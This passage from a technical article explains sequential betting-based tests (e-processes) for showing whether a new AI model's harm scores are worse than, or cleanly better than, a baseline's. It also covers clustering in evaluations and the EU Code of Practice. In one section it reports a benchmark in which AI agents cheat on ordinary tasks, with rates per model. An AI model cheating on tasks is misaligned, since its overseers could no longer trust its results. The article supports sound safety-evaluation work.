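In the running example, an alarm would be correct but would not establish dominance, because the baseline's scores still exceed z = 0 more often. A second monitor that tests whether the baseline is worse would therefore raise an alarm too. With independent scores and an average of four threshold e-processes, the original monitor needs about 2,500 comparisons to raise an alarm, and the reverse one needs about 3,600. Alarms in both directions are evidence that the CDFs cross. Dominance would mean that one model is worse however mild harms are weighed against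 severe ones, which an alarm alone does not show.

The absence of an alarm does not clear the new model. In the running example, the monitor would probably still be silent after 500 comparisons even though critical harm had tripled, because there would be only about 15 discordant pairs at z = 2 and an alarm requires about 51. A low e-value is not evidence of safety either, since a gambler who stakes nothing keeps exactly $1, an e-value of 1, whatever the models do.

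### Why clearance is hard to establish

To show that a new model is safer than the baseline at every threshold, the gambler must bet against the hypothesis that it is no safer at one or more thresholds. This non-dominance null is a union of hypotheses, one for each threshold z, so rejecting it requires evidence of improvement at every threshold. Rejecting the no-worse null requires only evidence that the new model is worse at one threshold.

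The non-dominance null is also not convex, meaning that a mixture of distributions in it can fall outside it. The no-worse null is convex, because any mixture of distributions that satisfy every inequality also satisfies them. Arnold and colleagues show that the non-dominance null is not convex with a small example, which the table restates for a three-level severity scale and two possible versions of the new model.

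| Severity reached | Baseline | Version A | Version B | Half A, half B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Version A is worse than the baseline at the lower threshold and version B is worse at the upper one, so neither should be cleared. But a model that behaves like A on a random half of its prompts and like B on the rest is safer than the baseline at both thresholds.

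Any e-variable for the non-dominance null that is computed from one comparison has an expected value of at most 1 under both A and B, because both belong to the null. Its expected value under the half-and-half model is the average of these two values, so it is also at most 1. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the growth rate under the half-and-half model is zero or negative. The gambler therefore cannot expect to build up evidence for this model, even though it deserves clearance.

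Arnold and colleagues conclude that no e-variable for the non-dominance null has a positive growth rate against every alternative. They rely on a general result from Zhang, Ramdas and Wang (2023), *On the existence of powerful p-values and e-values for composite hypotheses*. Under that result, if the null and the alternative each consist of all mixtures of a finite list of distributions, an e-value with a positive growth rate against the whole alternative exists exactly when the two sets do not overlap. An e-variable for the non-dominance null must also be valid for all mixtures of the distributions in that null, and some of those mixtures are models that should be cleared.

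The impossibility argument above covers only a single comparison, and Zhang and colleagues state their main results for "single-period" statistics, which are computed once from one batch of data. Over a long run, the data look visibly different because version A gives only level 1 responses, version B gives none, and the half-and-half model gives a mixture of all three levels. A gambler who keeps separate records for each threshold can use that difference.

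Another obstacle is that two CDFs always meet at the ends of the scale, because every score is at most the maximum. This is harmless on a five-level scale, where evaluators only need to compare the four thresholds below the top level, 4. On a continuous scale, the gap between the CDFs shrinks towards zero as the threshold approaches the maximum, so no amount of data can establish a difference at every threshold.

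The CDFs can also meet in the middle of the severity scale. If two models exceed any one threshold at exactly the same rate, the test cannot clear the new model, however much safer it is at the other thresholds. In OpenAI's comparison of 54,218 coding tasks, neither model produced a level 4 flag, so a gambler betting at z = 3 would have ended with the original $1. The test therefore could not have cleared GPT-6 Astra at every threshold.

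### Taking the smallest of the threshold e-processes

For a finite scale, Arnold and colleagues run a separate e-process at each threshold and take the smallest value. To clear a new model, the gambler at each threshold bets that the baseline exceeds that threshold more often than the new model does, so each comparison multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 − λD instead of 1 + λD. Evaluators clear the model once the smallest of the four wealth values reaches 1/α.

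If the null is true, there is some threshold where the new model is no safer, and the e-process there has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time. The smallest of the four e-processes can never be larger than that one, so its expected value is also at most 1, which makes the test valid. Evaluators do not need to know at which threshold the new model is no safer, or to correct for testing four thresholds. Each e-process has to reach 20, whereas an evaluator who wants to name one threshold after an alarm needs an e-process to reach 80. The four e-processes can reach 20 at different times, because a false clearance requires the e-process at a threshold where the new model is no safer to have reached 20 at some point.

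The gambler multiplies each of the four factors across comparisons, then takes the smallest of the four running products. If the gambler instead took the smallest factor after every comparison and multiplied those together, each smallest factor would be an e-variable for the non-dominance null, and the impossibility result would apply. That result does not apply to the smallest running product, which is an e-process but in general not a test supermartingale. In the half-and-half example with independent scores, this statistic would clear the model after about 960 comparisons.

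Arnold and colleagues also prove that no other e-process for this null grows appreciably faster in the long run, provided that the new model is safer by some fixed amount at every threshold and the cap on the stakes is close enough to 1. An e-process that is valid for the union must also be valid for the null at each threshold, so it cannot grow faster than the best bet at the threshold where evidence grows most slowly. The smallest of the single-threshold e-processes attains that rate. However, Arnold and colleagues warn that taking a minimum can be very conservative in practice.

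To show that the new model's harms dominate the baseline's, evaluators take the smallest of the four e-processes that measure evidence that the new model is worse. In the running example, this minimum would stay low because the new model does better at z = 0 and ties at z = 1.

### How long clearance takes

Suppose a new model halves every rate in the running example's baseline, so it reaches levels 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.05, 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001. Suppose also that the scores within each pair are independent. The growth-rate formula then gives the following averages for α = 0.05, assuming the best stake at each threshold.

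| Threshold | Baseline → new model | Discordant pairs needed | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 0 | 10% → 5% | 46 | 330 |
| z = 1 | 4% → 2% | 50 | 860 |
| z = 2 | 1% → 0.5% | 52 | 3,500 |
| z = 3 | 0.2% → 0.1% | 53 | 17,600 |

The evidence at z = 0 is sufficient after about 330 comparisons, but the model can't be cleared until the evidence at z = 3 is sufficient too. By then the e-process at z = 0 will be extremely large, and the excess does nothing to speed up clearance.

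If the two models were reversed, so that the new one doubled every rate, the monitor would raise an alarm after at most about 480 comparisons on average, because it can use whichever threshold gives evidence fastest. Clearing a new model that halves every rate takes more than thirty times as many comparisons.

The wait would be shorter if the new model gave critical responses only on prompts where the baseline also did. Clearance at z = 3 would then take five discordant pairs, or about 5,000 comparisons on average. Evaluators could also drop z = 3 and clear the model at the other thresholds after about 3,500 independent pairs, but they would then have no finding about critical harm, which is probably what the people making the release decision care about most.

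### Clearance on a continuous scale

A continuous scale has too many thresholds to run a separate e-process for each, so Arnold and colleagues use time-uniform confidence bands, which set lower and upper limits on a model's whole CDF at every moment.

Evaluators choose a range of thresholds in advance and build a band for each model, with an error probability of at most α/2 per band. They clear the new model over that range if its lower limit is above the baseline's upper limit at every threshold. If both bands are correct, the new model's CDF must then be higher throughout the range. A false clearance can therefore happen only if at least one band is wrong, and the probability of that is at most α.

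The test has power one if the true CDFs differ by at least some ε > 0 throughout the range and the bands keep narrowing. Evaluators do not need to know ε, but it determines how long they wait. The range has to stop short of the ends of the scale, where no such gap can exist. Arnold and colleagues note that Davidson and Duclos (2013) reached the same conclusion about fixed-sample tests, which can in effect affirm first-order dominance only over a restricted range.

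Bands work poorly for rare harms. In the worked example, the models' rates of critical harm differ by 0.001. A standard band of constant width, valid only at one fixed sample size, would need more than 7 million responses from each model to separate the CDFs at the critical level. A time-uniform band of constant width would need even more. If the severe end of a continuous scale matters, evaluators would do better to choose a few thresholds in advance and use the smallest of the e-processes for those thresholds, although the result would then apply only at those thresholds.

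### Allowing a tolerance margin

A developer may be content to show that a new model is not meaningfully worse, which medical researchers call non-inferiority. They fix a margin δ beforehand and try to reject the hypothesis that the new treatment is worse by δ or more. *Survival analysis under non-proportional hazards* (2020) applies this idea to survival curves, which give the probability that a patient lives beyond each point in time, much as 1 − F(z) gives the probability that a score exceeds z. The new treatment passes if the upper confidence bound on the difference is below δ.

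For harm scores, the gambler can bet against the hypothesis that the new model exceeds z more often by at least δ, using the factor

1 + λ(δ − D), with λ between 0 and 1.

Its expected value is at most 1 whenever P(Y > z) − P(X > z) is δ or more. The null is still a union over thresholds, so evaluators still take the smallest e-process, but ties no longer prevent the test from rejecting. If neither model ever gives a critical response, D is always 0 and the wealth grows by a factor of 1 + λδ with each comparison. With λ = 1 and a margin of 0.1 percentage points, about 3,000 such comparisons bring the wealth to 20. The ends of a continuous scale are no longer a problem either, because a gap of zero is within the margin.

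The margin also reduces the number of comparisons needed. In the worked example, a margin of 0.1 percentage points at z = 3 cuts the average from 17,600 to about 4,800. But the conclusion is weaker, because a new model could pass while raising the rate of critical harm by almost half, from 0.2% to just under 0.3%. If every approved model became the baseline for the next, five releases could take the rate from 0.2% to nearly 0.7%. Severe levels therefore need smaller margins than mild ones. A relative margin, such as "at most 10% more often than the baseline", adjusts to the baseline's rate automatically, but the test then gains no evidence if neither model ever exceeds the threshold.

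Evaluators can also build a margin into the alarm by betting only against excesses larger than δ. A model that gave one more mildly harmful response per 1,000 would then not set it off. Almost dominance, which limits the total area of the violations, is harder to test, and Arnold and colleagues list powerful anytime-valid tests for it as an open problem.

Koobs and Koning (2026) argue in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* that researchers can rarely justify a fixed margin objectively and should report the smallest margin that the data support. This margin is an upper confidence limit on how much worse the new option could be, and decision makers can compare it with what they consider tolerable. They say a test at a fixed margin is appropriate only when the loss depends solely on whether the true difference exceeds that margin.

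Critics reply that a margin chosen from the data will always pass a test on the same data. In 2003 Ng pointed out that an identical repeat of the experiment would pass at that margin only half the time, and called the practice exploratory. Koobs and Koning answer that the error rate of that test is irrelevant, because the reported limit is itself guaranteed to cover the true difference with probability 1 − α. Regulators have so far sided with the critics, and the European Medicines Agency kept fixed margins in its 2025 draft guidance.

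Researchers can also compute an e-value for every possible margin and decide afterwards how much certainty to require. After 3,000 clean comparisons, the same data support a margin of 0.10 percentage points with an e-value of 20, or 0.15 with an e-value of 100. Researchers who choose the error level α after seeing the results get a different guarantee from the usual one: the probability of error at the chosen level, divided by that level, averages at most 1. This flexibility is attractive for a safety team, but a developer keen to release a model would still have a reason to call whatever margin emerged acceptable. Agreeing on a maximum margin beforehand prevents this.

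### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU Code of Practice

European AI regulation already has a category that sounds as if it clears a model as safe. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can follow to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". The Commission will start enforcing the underlying rules on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

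The *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lets a provider classify a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of human control. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have passed a full risk assessment that was reported to the EU's AI Office. The provider must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

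The new model must then meet three conditions. First, the provider foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise. Second, the model scores no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error", on light-weight benchmarks of general abilities and of abilities relevant to the risk. Third, there are no known differences in capabilities, propensities or safety mitigations that could foreseeably lead to a "material increase in the systemic risk", and no other reasonable grounds to expect one. Providers may disregard minor capability gains that do not materially raise the risk, and they must allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty such as measurement error.

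A provider whose model qualifies can skip independent external evaluation for that risk. It also need not give outside evaluators free access for that risk after release, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the provider has identified, the provider need not update that report every six months either. The provider still has to write the report and justify the classification in it. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or to meet the requirements it had skipped.

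The Code does not require a test of dominance or of any other relation between harm distributions. It mentions statistical significance and power only in its glossary, as examples of how a provider might show that an evaluation is sound. It does not set an α, a sample size or a numerical margin.

Clearance with a tolerance margin is one possible reading of "similarly safe or safer", but the Code sets different conditions. Its benchmarks measure what a model can do, while severity scores measure the harm in what it did. A more capable model that refused dangerous requests more reliably could pass a clearance test but fail the benchmark condition, while a less capable model could meet that condition but take destructive actions more often. Severity comparisons bear more directly on the condition about propensities. But that condition requires only that there be no *known* difference, and a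 provider that had run 500 comparisons without an alarm might not know of a difference that exists. Evidence of clearance at the relevant thresholds, or a reported upper limit on the increase at each, would help the AI Office judge how thoroughly the provider had looked for differences.

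## Whether harm scores are independent

The sample sizes for alarms and clearance assumed that each comparison is independent of the others. Evaluators often break that assumption on purpose, for example when they ask a model the same question five times, write fifty prompts from one template, or score every turn of a long conversation. Some kinds of dependence are harmless, but others can make a false alarm almost certain.

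### What the guarantee requires

The limit on false alarms holds if, at every threshold z and before every comparison t,

E[D_t(z) | everything seen so far] ≤ 0.

As before, D_t(z) is 1 if only the new model's score exceeds z, −1 if only the baseline's does, and 0 otherwise. The condition means that, given the past, the new model's score is no more likely than the baseline's to exceed z on the next comparison. This is enough to make the gambler's wealth a test supermartingale for any predictable stakes. The strong null, as Arnold and colleagues call it, is the hypothesis that the condition holds at every step. Their validity proof also applies to this null.

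Independent pairs satisfy the condition whenever the no-worse null is true. Earlier pairs don't affect the next one, so the expected value of D_t(z) is P(Y > z) − P(X > z), which is at most zero under the null. The pairs need not be identically distributed, so an evaluation could start with easy prompts and move to hard ones, as long as the new model is no worse on either kind.

"Everything seen so far" must exclude the next prompt, so evaluators have to set the stake without looking at that prompt. The null hypothesis allows the new model to be worse on some prompts if it is better on others. A gambler who read each prompt before betting could therefore bet only where the new model is weak, and make money even if the null were true.

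The theorem that a worse model eventually triggers an alarm also requires i.i.d. pairs, because without them the estimated stakes may never settle near their best values. Under the condition above alone, false alarms stay rare, but the test may miss a worse model.

### How repeated prompts cause false alarms

Suppose that on half of all prompts only the new model exceeds the threshold, and on the other half only the baseline does. The two models exceed it equally often, so the null hypothesis is true. The evaluator draws prompts at random but runs each one twice, and the two runs always give the same result.

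A gambler can exploit this by betting nothing on the first run of each prompt, then staking everything on the second run if the first went against the new model, and nothing otherwise. The gambler's wealth doubles on every prompt where the new model is worse and never falls. Starting from 1, it passes the alarm level of 20 at the fifth such prompt, when it reaches 32. This takes ten prompts on average, and the probability of a false alarm within twenty prompts is more than 99%.

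Every stake depends only on past data, so the bets are predictable. But the condition fails on the second run when the first run went against the new model, because the second run's payoff is then certain to be 1, even though it averages zero over all prompts.

Identical runs also invalidate a test with a fixed stake, even though the stake isn't chosen to exploit them. With a stake of λ, two identical runs multiply the wealth by (1 + λ)² or (1 − λ)² with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1 + λ², which exceeds 1 for any positive stake. With λ = 0.4 and two identical runs per prompt, the probability of a false alarm is between 16% and 22% if the test continues indefinitely. With five identical runs per prompt, it is between 39% and 55%.

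Estimating the stake from past pairs, as Arnold and colleagues do, exploits the repeats less than betting only on second runs. But with the stake capped at 0.9, three bad prompts at the start are enough for an alarm. The first run earns nothing and each of the next five multiplies the wealth by 1.9, bringing it to 24.8. Three bad prompts in a row have a probability of 12.5%, so the false alarm rate is at least that high. The more cautious version, which adds one imaginary pair of each kind, needs four bad prompts in a row. That has a probability of 6.25%, still above the intended 5%.

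These figures assume that repeated runs always agree. In a real evaluation they agree only some of the time, and the increase in false alarms depends on how often they do. Arnold and colleagues simulated only independent pairs, so the increase would have to be measured on real harm scores.

An alarm from repeated prompts does refute a narrower hypothesis, that the new model is no worse on any individual prompt. If that were true, each fresh answer would have an expected payoff of at most zero, even when the prompt is repeated. But almost every update makes a model worse on some prompts, so rejecting this hypothesis is weak evidence that the update is more harmful overall.

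The same problem affects teams that extend an evaluation. In the earlier example, a second run raised the gambler's wealth from $6 to $24. If that run had reused the 5,000 tasks from the first, the team could not have multiplied the two results, because the first run had already shown which tasks the new model handles badly.

### One bet per cluster

A cluster is a group of responses that resemble one another because they share something, such as a prompt, a template, a conversation or a user. The repair is to make one bet per cluster. For cluster j, let D̄_j(z) be the average of D(z) over all its comparisons. The cluster then multiplies the wealth at that threshold by

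1 + λ_j(z)D̄_j(z),

with the stake fixed before the cluster begins. This has the same form as the factor for unpaired batches. If the clusters are independent and the new model is no worse on average across clusters, D̄_j(z) has an expected value of at most zero given all earlier clusters. Correlation within a cluster doesn't matter, because it affects how much an average varies but not its expected value. In the thought experiment, each prompt would now count once and the gambler could no longer bet on a known result.

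The gambler can still divide the money among thresholds, and the alarm level stays at 1/α. The best stake has no simple formula here, so evaluators can use Cover's universal portfolio, as in the test for the increasing convex order.

The cluster version of the test needs more data. In the running example, the rate of high or critical harm rises from 1% to 2%, and each model answers every prompt five times. A test that treats the comparisons as independent would raise an alarm after about 1,740 of them on average. If the five answers to a prompt are unrelated, the cluster version needs about 420 prompts, or 2,100 comparisons. If they are always identical, it needs 1,740 prompts, or 8,700 comparisons, because the last four answers add no information.

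Larger clusters require more comparisons, about 8,000 on average with 25 unrelated answers per prompt. At that size, one bad answer moves the cluster's average by only 0.04, so even a gambler who stakes everything risks 4% of their wealth on each answer, when about a third would be best. When grading is the main expense, evaluators should use many prompts with few answers each.

Each cluster can at most double the wealth, so reaching the alarm threshold of 20 takes at least five clusters, however many responses each contains.

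When clusters differ in size, their weighting affects what the test compares. Averaging the payoffs within each cluster gives every cluster the same weight, so a user with 200 messages counts as much as one with two. If evaluators want every response to count equally, they can fix a maximum cluster size M in advance and divide the sum of each cluster's payoffs by M instead of by the cluster's own size. The factor remains valid, but small clusters contribute little evidence.

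The order of the clusters matters too. If harmful conversations tend to run longer, a monitor that adds conversations as they finish will include too many harmless ones at first and too many harmful ones later. Evaluators can avoid this by adding conversations in the order they began.

### Design effects and effective sample size

Survey statisticians measure the loss from clustering by the design effect,

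DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average cluster size and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, which is 0 if responses in the same cluster are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent responses that would carry about as much information.

Kaur shows that even a small correlation of ρ = 0.1 gives clusters of 10 a design effect of 1.9 and clusters of 25 a design effect of 3.4. If the 520 prompts in AdvBench came in families of 25 with that correlation, the effective sample size would be about 153. Kaur warns that the effective sample size is an approximation based on variance, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which represents the correlation directly, for exact work. Clustering makes a run without failures more likely for a model with a given harm rate, so such a run is weaker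 evidence of safety.

By a rough calculation for small fixed stakes, a monitor that ignores clusters has a false alarm rate of about α^(1/DEFF) over an unlimited run, where DEFF is the design effect and ρ is now the correlation between payoffs. At α = 0.05, a design effect of 1.9 raises the rate to about 21%, and 3.4 raises it to about 41%. Evaluators could in principle compensate by dividing the log wealth by the design effect, but the correction would be approximate and they would have to know ρ, which they don't need if they bet once per cluster.

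Clustering would also weaken the evidence in OpenAI's comparison of past coding tasks. With an assumed design effect of 3.4, chance would produce a split as wide as 73 severe flags to 34 in about one in 25 evaluations, compared with well under one in a thousand if the flags were independent.

### How clustered real evaluations are

The best-known measurements come from tests of ability. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought clustered standard errors from the social sciences to language model evaluation. A standard error measures how much an average score would vary if someone repeated the evaluation with new questions. The clustered version allows for questions that come in groups. When two models answer the same questions, it is

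SE = (1/n) √[Σ_c (Σ_i (d_ic − d̄))²],

where n is the number of questions, d_ic is the difference between the models' scores on question i of cluster c, and d̄ is the average difference. The inner sum adds up deviations within a cluster before squaring. If they all point the same way, the total is large. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel.

Miller computed ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM translates the same math problems into several languages. The effective sample sizes in the table come from the squared ratio of the two standard errors.

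| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

Clustering varies greatly, even between two reading tests. These ratios each describe a single model's score. The difference between two models' scores may be less clustered, because a hard passage lowers both and part of that effect cancels. Nobody appears to have published such ratios for paired harm scores.

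Clustered standard errors are unreliable in small evaluations because, like most error bars, they rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), a large-sample result. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested them on simulated data sets of 3 to 100 questions. With few questions, both ordinary and clustered intervals contained the true score less often than they should have. Of the methods tried, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters was accurate at every size. Betting once per cluster uses no large-sample approximation, so its false alarm rate stays below α even with few clusters, though it then has less power.

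Published safety results rarely contain enough detail to work out the clustering. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Its model card reports four failures among 328 prompts, where a failure is a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. If the prompts are the independent units, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 0.33% to 3.09%.

However, Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The four failures are counted by prompt, so nobody can calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience. For one of the four prompts, according to the card, about half of the sampled responses were affected. Independent responses with a failure rate near 1% would produce far fewer failures than that, so the responses to that prompt were clearly correlated. In nine safety disclosures from AI developers, Kaur found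 only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials, and none with information about clustering.

### Many runs from 25 scenarios

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a benchmark of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios span 11 software environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. Each model therefore gets at least 125 runs, but these come from only 25 scenarios.

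OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. With Astra as the baseline and Neon as the new model, a monitor would raise an alarm after about 86 paired runs on average if every run were independent.

With one bet per scenario, the test could not raise an alarm in this comparison. Each scenario can multiply the wealth by at most 1 plus the share of Neon's runs that involved cheating. Those shares average 0.08 across the 25 scenarios, and the product of the 25 factors is largest when they are all equal, so the wealth can never exceed 1.08²⁵, or about 6.8. Only a much larger difference could trigger an alarm, such as the one between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8% of runs.

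The right calculation depends on the claim. If a team wants to know whether Neon cheats more often in scenarios like these, it has 25 pieces of evidence, or perhaps only 11 if scenarios in the same environment resemble one another. If it cares only about these scenarios, it can treat runs as the unit, provided it picks a scenario at random before each comparison, allows repeats, and does a new run of both models each time. The stake must be set before the scenario is picked. A scenario that the new model has already failed is then no more likely than any other to come next, so knowing of the failure gives the gambler no advantage.

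In general, the cluster should be the largest group whose members share something that could affect the result. A prompt may come from a template, and the template may belong to a category of attack. If the claim is meant to cover new templates, the cluster should be the template, even if each prompt appears only once.

### Repeated answers, templates, conversations and users

Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Repeated answers at a high temperature can differ widely, but they still share whatever makes the prompt easy or hard to handle safely. Miller therefore advises averaging the scores of the answers to each question before calculating a standard error. *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluation results, resamples whole questions for the same reason (Chandrahas, 2026).

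Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem. If it made every repeat identical, five answers would contain no more information than one. In practice some variation remains. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) traces it partly to servers processing several users' requests together. Computers round numbers as they add them, so grouping requests differently can slightly change a total. If two candidate words are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer can then diverge.

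Joshi and colleagues also argue that rare dangerous answers often appear only when evaluators sample a prompt many times. This is a good reason to repeat prompts when looking for failures, and placing one bet per prompt lets evaluators keep the extra answers. When evaluators are measuring an average, though, extra repeats soon add little precision. In Miller's example, the probability of a correct answer varies uniformly from 0 to 1 across questions. Two answers per question reduce the variance of the average score by a third compared with one answer, and four reduce it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds, but adding enough new questions can bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

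Templates create clusters that are harder to see because the prompts look different. Kaur points out that developers build many benchmarks from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases. A model that has learned to refuse one version may refuse them all. Evaluators should record which template each prompt came from when they write it, because grouping the prompts after seeing the scores would let the results influence the clusters.

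In a conversation, each answer becomes part of the input for the next. A model that has agreed to help with a harmful plan may keep helping for ten more turns, and a monitor that bet on every turn would count one failure ten times. Evaluators can average over the turns or give each conversation a single score, such as the highest severity it reached. Using the highest severity tests something slightly different, whether the new model produces more conversations that reach a given severity, and may suit safety decisions better. OpenAI's replay of coding tasks avoided this repetition by scoring only the final turn of each task.

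Red-team testers often build each attempt on the last one. Kaur treats a series of such attempts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts. A second independent trial would start from scratch with a different tester or random seed.

Responses to the same user also form a cluster. Someone who asks for dangerous advice today may ask for more tomorrow, and one employee's coding tasks may all involve the same fragile database. In live traffic, a user can always come back, so the cluster is never complete. Evaluators could use only the first response to each user, or bet once on each user's first week and ignore that user afterwards. The two models should also serve similar groups of users, which random assignment achieves on average.

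Arnold and colleagues' baseball study has a similar weakness. They acknowledge that a "streaky" pitcher's outcomes against different batters in one game may be related. One bad game could produce several unfavourable pairs, so a stricter analysis would make one bet per game. Harm scores can also be dependent if the same grader, whether a person or a model, makes the same mistake on many responses.

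### Fixed benchmarks

Most benchmarks are fixed lists of prompts, and evaluators usually go through the list once. This is sampling without replacement, because each prompt can be drawn only once. Its effect on the guarantee depends on what the evaluators want to conclude.

To generalise to a wider population of prompts, the team has to assume that the benchmark is a random sample from it. Miller makes this assumption explicitly, imagining an infinite "super-population" of questions. Going through the sample once then gives independent pairs, so the condition holds. The assumption is strong for a hand-written benchmark, and it fails if the prompts come in related groups.

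If the conclusion concerns only the benchmark itself, the comparisons are dependent even in random order. Suppose there are N prompts, and treat the pair of scores for each as settled before the order is drawn. Let s be the sum of the payoffs so far at threshold z, and R the number of prompts left. If the new model is no worse over the whole list, all N payoffs add up to at most zero, so those that remain add up to at most −s. The expected payoff of the next prompt is therefore at most

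−s/R.

When the new model has looked worse so far, s is positive and the condition holds by a margin. When it has looked better, s is negative and the next payoff may be positive on average. For example, suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts, and each model does better on 50 of them. If the new model does better on all of the first ten, the baseline does better on 50 of the remaining 90 and the new model on 40, so a bet against the new model would now make a profit on average.

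The stake that Arnold and colleagues estimate from past pairs happens to avoid this problem. It is positive only when more discordant pairs have gone against the new model than in its favour, and then s is positive and the next payoff is negative on average. Otherwise the stake is zero. Their e-process is therefore valid for a fixed benchmark in random order, although their proof does not cover this case.

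This result concerns the scores that one complete run would produce. A team that finished the run could answer the question by counting, so the monitor helps only by letting the team stop early. If the team wants to know the models' underlying failure rates on the same prompts, it can draw prompts at random, allowing repeats, and collect new answers each time, as with the 25 scenarios.

Random order is essential in either case. Many benchmarks list prompts by category, so a monitor that followed the list might process all the prompts on which the new model is weak before any on which it is strong.

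The table lists common designs and whether single comparisons satisfy the condition under the no-worse null.

| Design | Does the condition hold for single comparisons? | Unit for each bet |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts drawn at random, one answer from each model | Yes | Prompt |
| Several answers to each prompt | No, unless the new model is no worse on every prompt | Prompt |
| Prompts written from templates or by rewording | No, if the claim covers new templates | Template or family of rewordings |
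| Conversations scored at every turn | Not in general | Conversation |
| Red-team campaign in which each attempt builds on the last | Not in general | Campaign |
| Live traffic with returning users | Not in general | User, counted once |
| A few scenarios with many runs, to generalise to similar scenarios | No | Scenario, or environment if scenarios share one |
| Fixed benchmark or set of scenarios, drawn at random with repeats and run afresh, for a claim about that set | Yes, if the stake is set before each draw | Run |
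| Fixed benchmark, each prompt used once in random order, to generalise to a wider population | Yes, if the benchmark is a random sample without families of prompts | Prompt |
| Fixed benchmark, each prompt used once in random order, for a claim about that run | Not for every stake, but Arnold and colleagues' estimated stake is valid | Prompt |
| Second pass through the same benchmark, added to the first | No | Prompt, with both passes averaged into one bet |

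## When prompts, users or models change during monitoring

Live evaluations often violate the "identically distributed" part of the i.i.d. assumption too. Red-team testers switch to whichever kind of attack worked last, the mix of users shifts from week to week, and developers patch a model during a run, as OpenAI did after SecureBio's preliminary findings. Many of these changes don't affect the limit on false alarms, but they do change what an alarm means.

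### No worse every time, or no worse on average

When harm rates can change, "no worse" can mean two things. Under the strong null, the new model is no worse at any threshold on any comparison, given the past. The dominance e-process tests this null without modification. Arnold and colleagues also define a weak null, under which the new model only has to be no worse on average so far. If δ_t(z) is the expected value of D_t(z) given everything seen before comparison t, the weak null is that the average of δ_1(z), …, δ_t(z) is at most zero at every threshold z, for every t.

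The strong null allows the rates to drift and the developer to swap in a patched model, as long as no version is worse than the baseline while it is in use. An alarm means the new model was worse at some threshold at some time. After a patch, the alarm may apply only to the withdrawn version, so a claim about the latest version needs a new e-process that starts at 1.

Rejecting the strong null may reveal little about which model is more harmful overall. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of a forecaster who is slightly better than a rival every Sunday and much worse on the other six days. A powerful test will reject the hypothesis that this forecaster is never better, even though the rival is clearly better overall. Similarly, a new model that was slightly more harmful on Sundays and much less harmful on other days would violate the strong null but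 not the weak one.

The usual e-process is not valid for the weak null, because a gambler who stakes money only on Sundays would make a profit even though the weak null is true. Arnold and colleagues therefore recommend an exponential e-variable. In the version that Choe and Ramdas use, the evidence at threshold z after t comparisons is

exp{λ[D₁(z) + … + D_t(z)] − ψ(λ)V_t(z)}, with ψ(λ) = [−log(1 − 2λ) − 2λ]/4.

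Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1/2, and V_t(z) is the sum of the squared differences between each D and the average of the earlier Ds. The first term depends only on the total, so losses on weekdays offset gains on Sundays. The second term subtracts enough to allow for chance variation. Evaluators can average the result over several values of λ and over the thresholds, with weights fixed in advance.

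The usual bet fails for the weak null only because the gambler varies the stakes and weights. If both stay constant, the expected values of the factors at a single threshold multiply to at most exp{λ[δ₁(z) + … + δ_t(z)]}, which is at most 1 under that null, so the ordinary product is valid. But the gambler then has to guess good stakes in advance and can't move money towards the thresholds where the new model looks worse.

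The exponential version needs more data than the ordinary bet. In the running example, where the rate of high or critical harm doubles from 1% to 2%, it takes about 2,530 comparisons on average with the best λ, compared with 1,740 for the ordinary bet.

The weak null can also remain true during a dangerous period. Suppose the baseline's rate of severe harm is 1%, and the new model's is 0.5% for the first 10,000 comparisons and 1.5% for the next 10,000. The new model's average rate never exceeds the baseline's, so the weak null is true throughout, even though the new model causes severe harm 50% more often than the baseline during the second 10,000. A team deciding whether to keep a model in service should care more about the present rate than about the average since launch.

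### A red team that samples only hostile prompts

Which model looks worse can depend on the choice of prompts. In this invented example, 90% of traffic is routine and 10% comes from hostile users trying to get harmful answers. The table shows how often each model's responses score at least 3.

| Traffic | Share | Baseline | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
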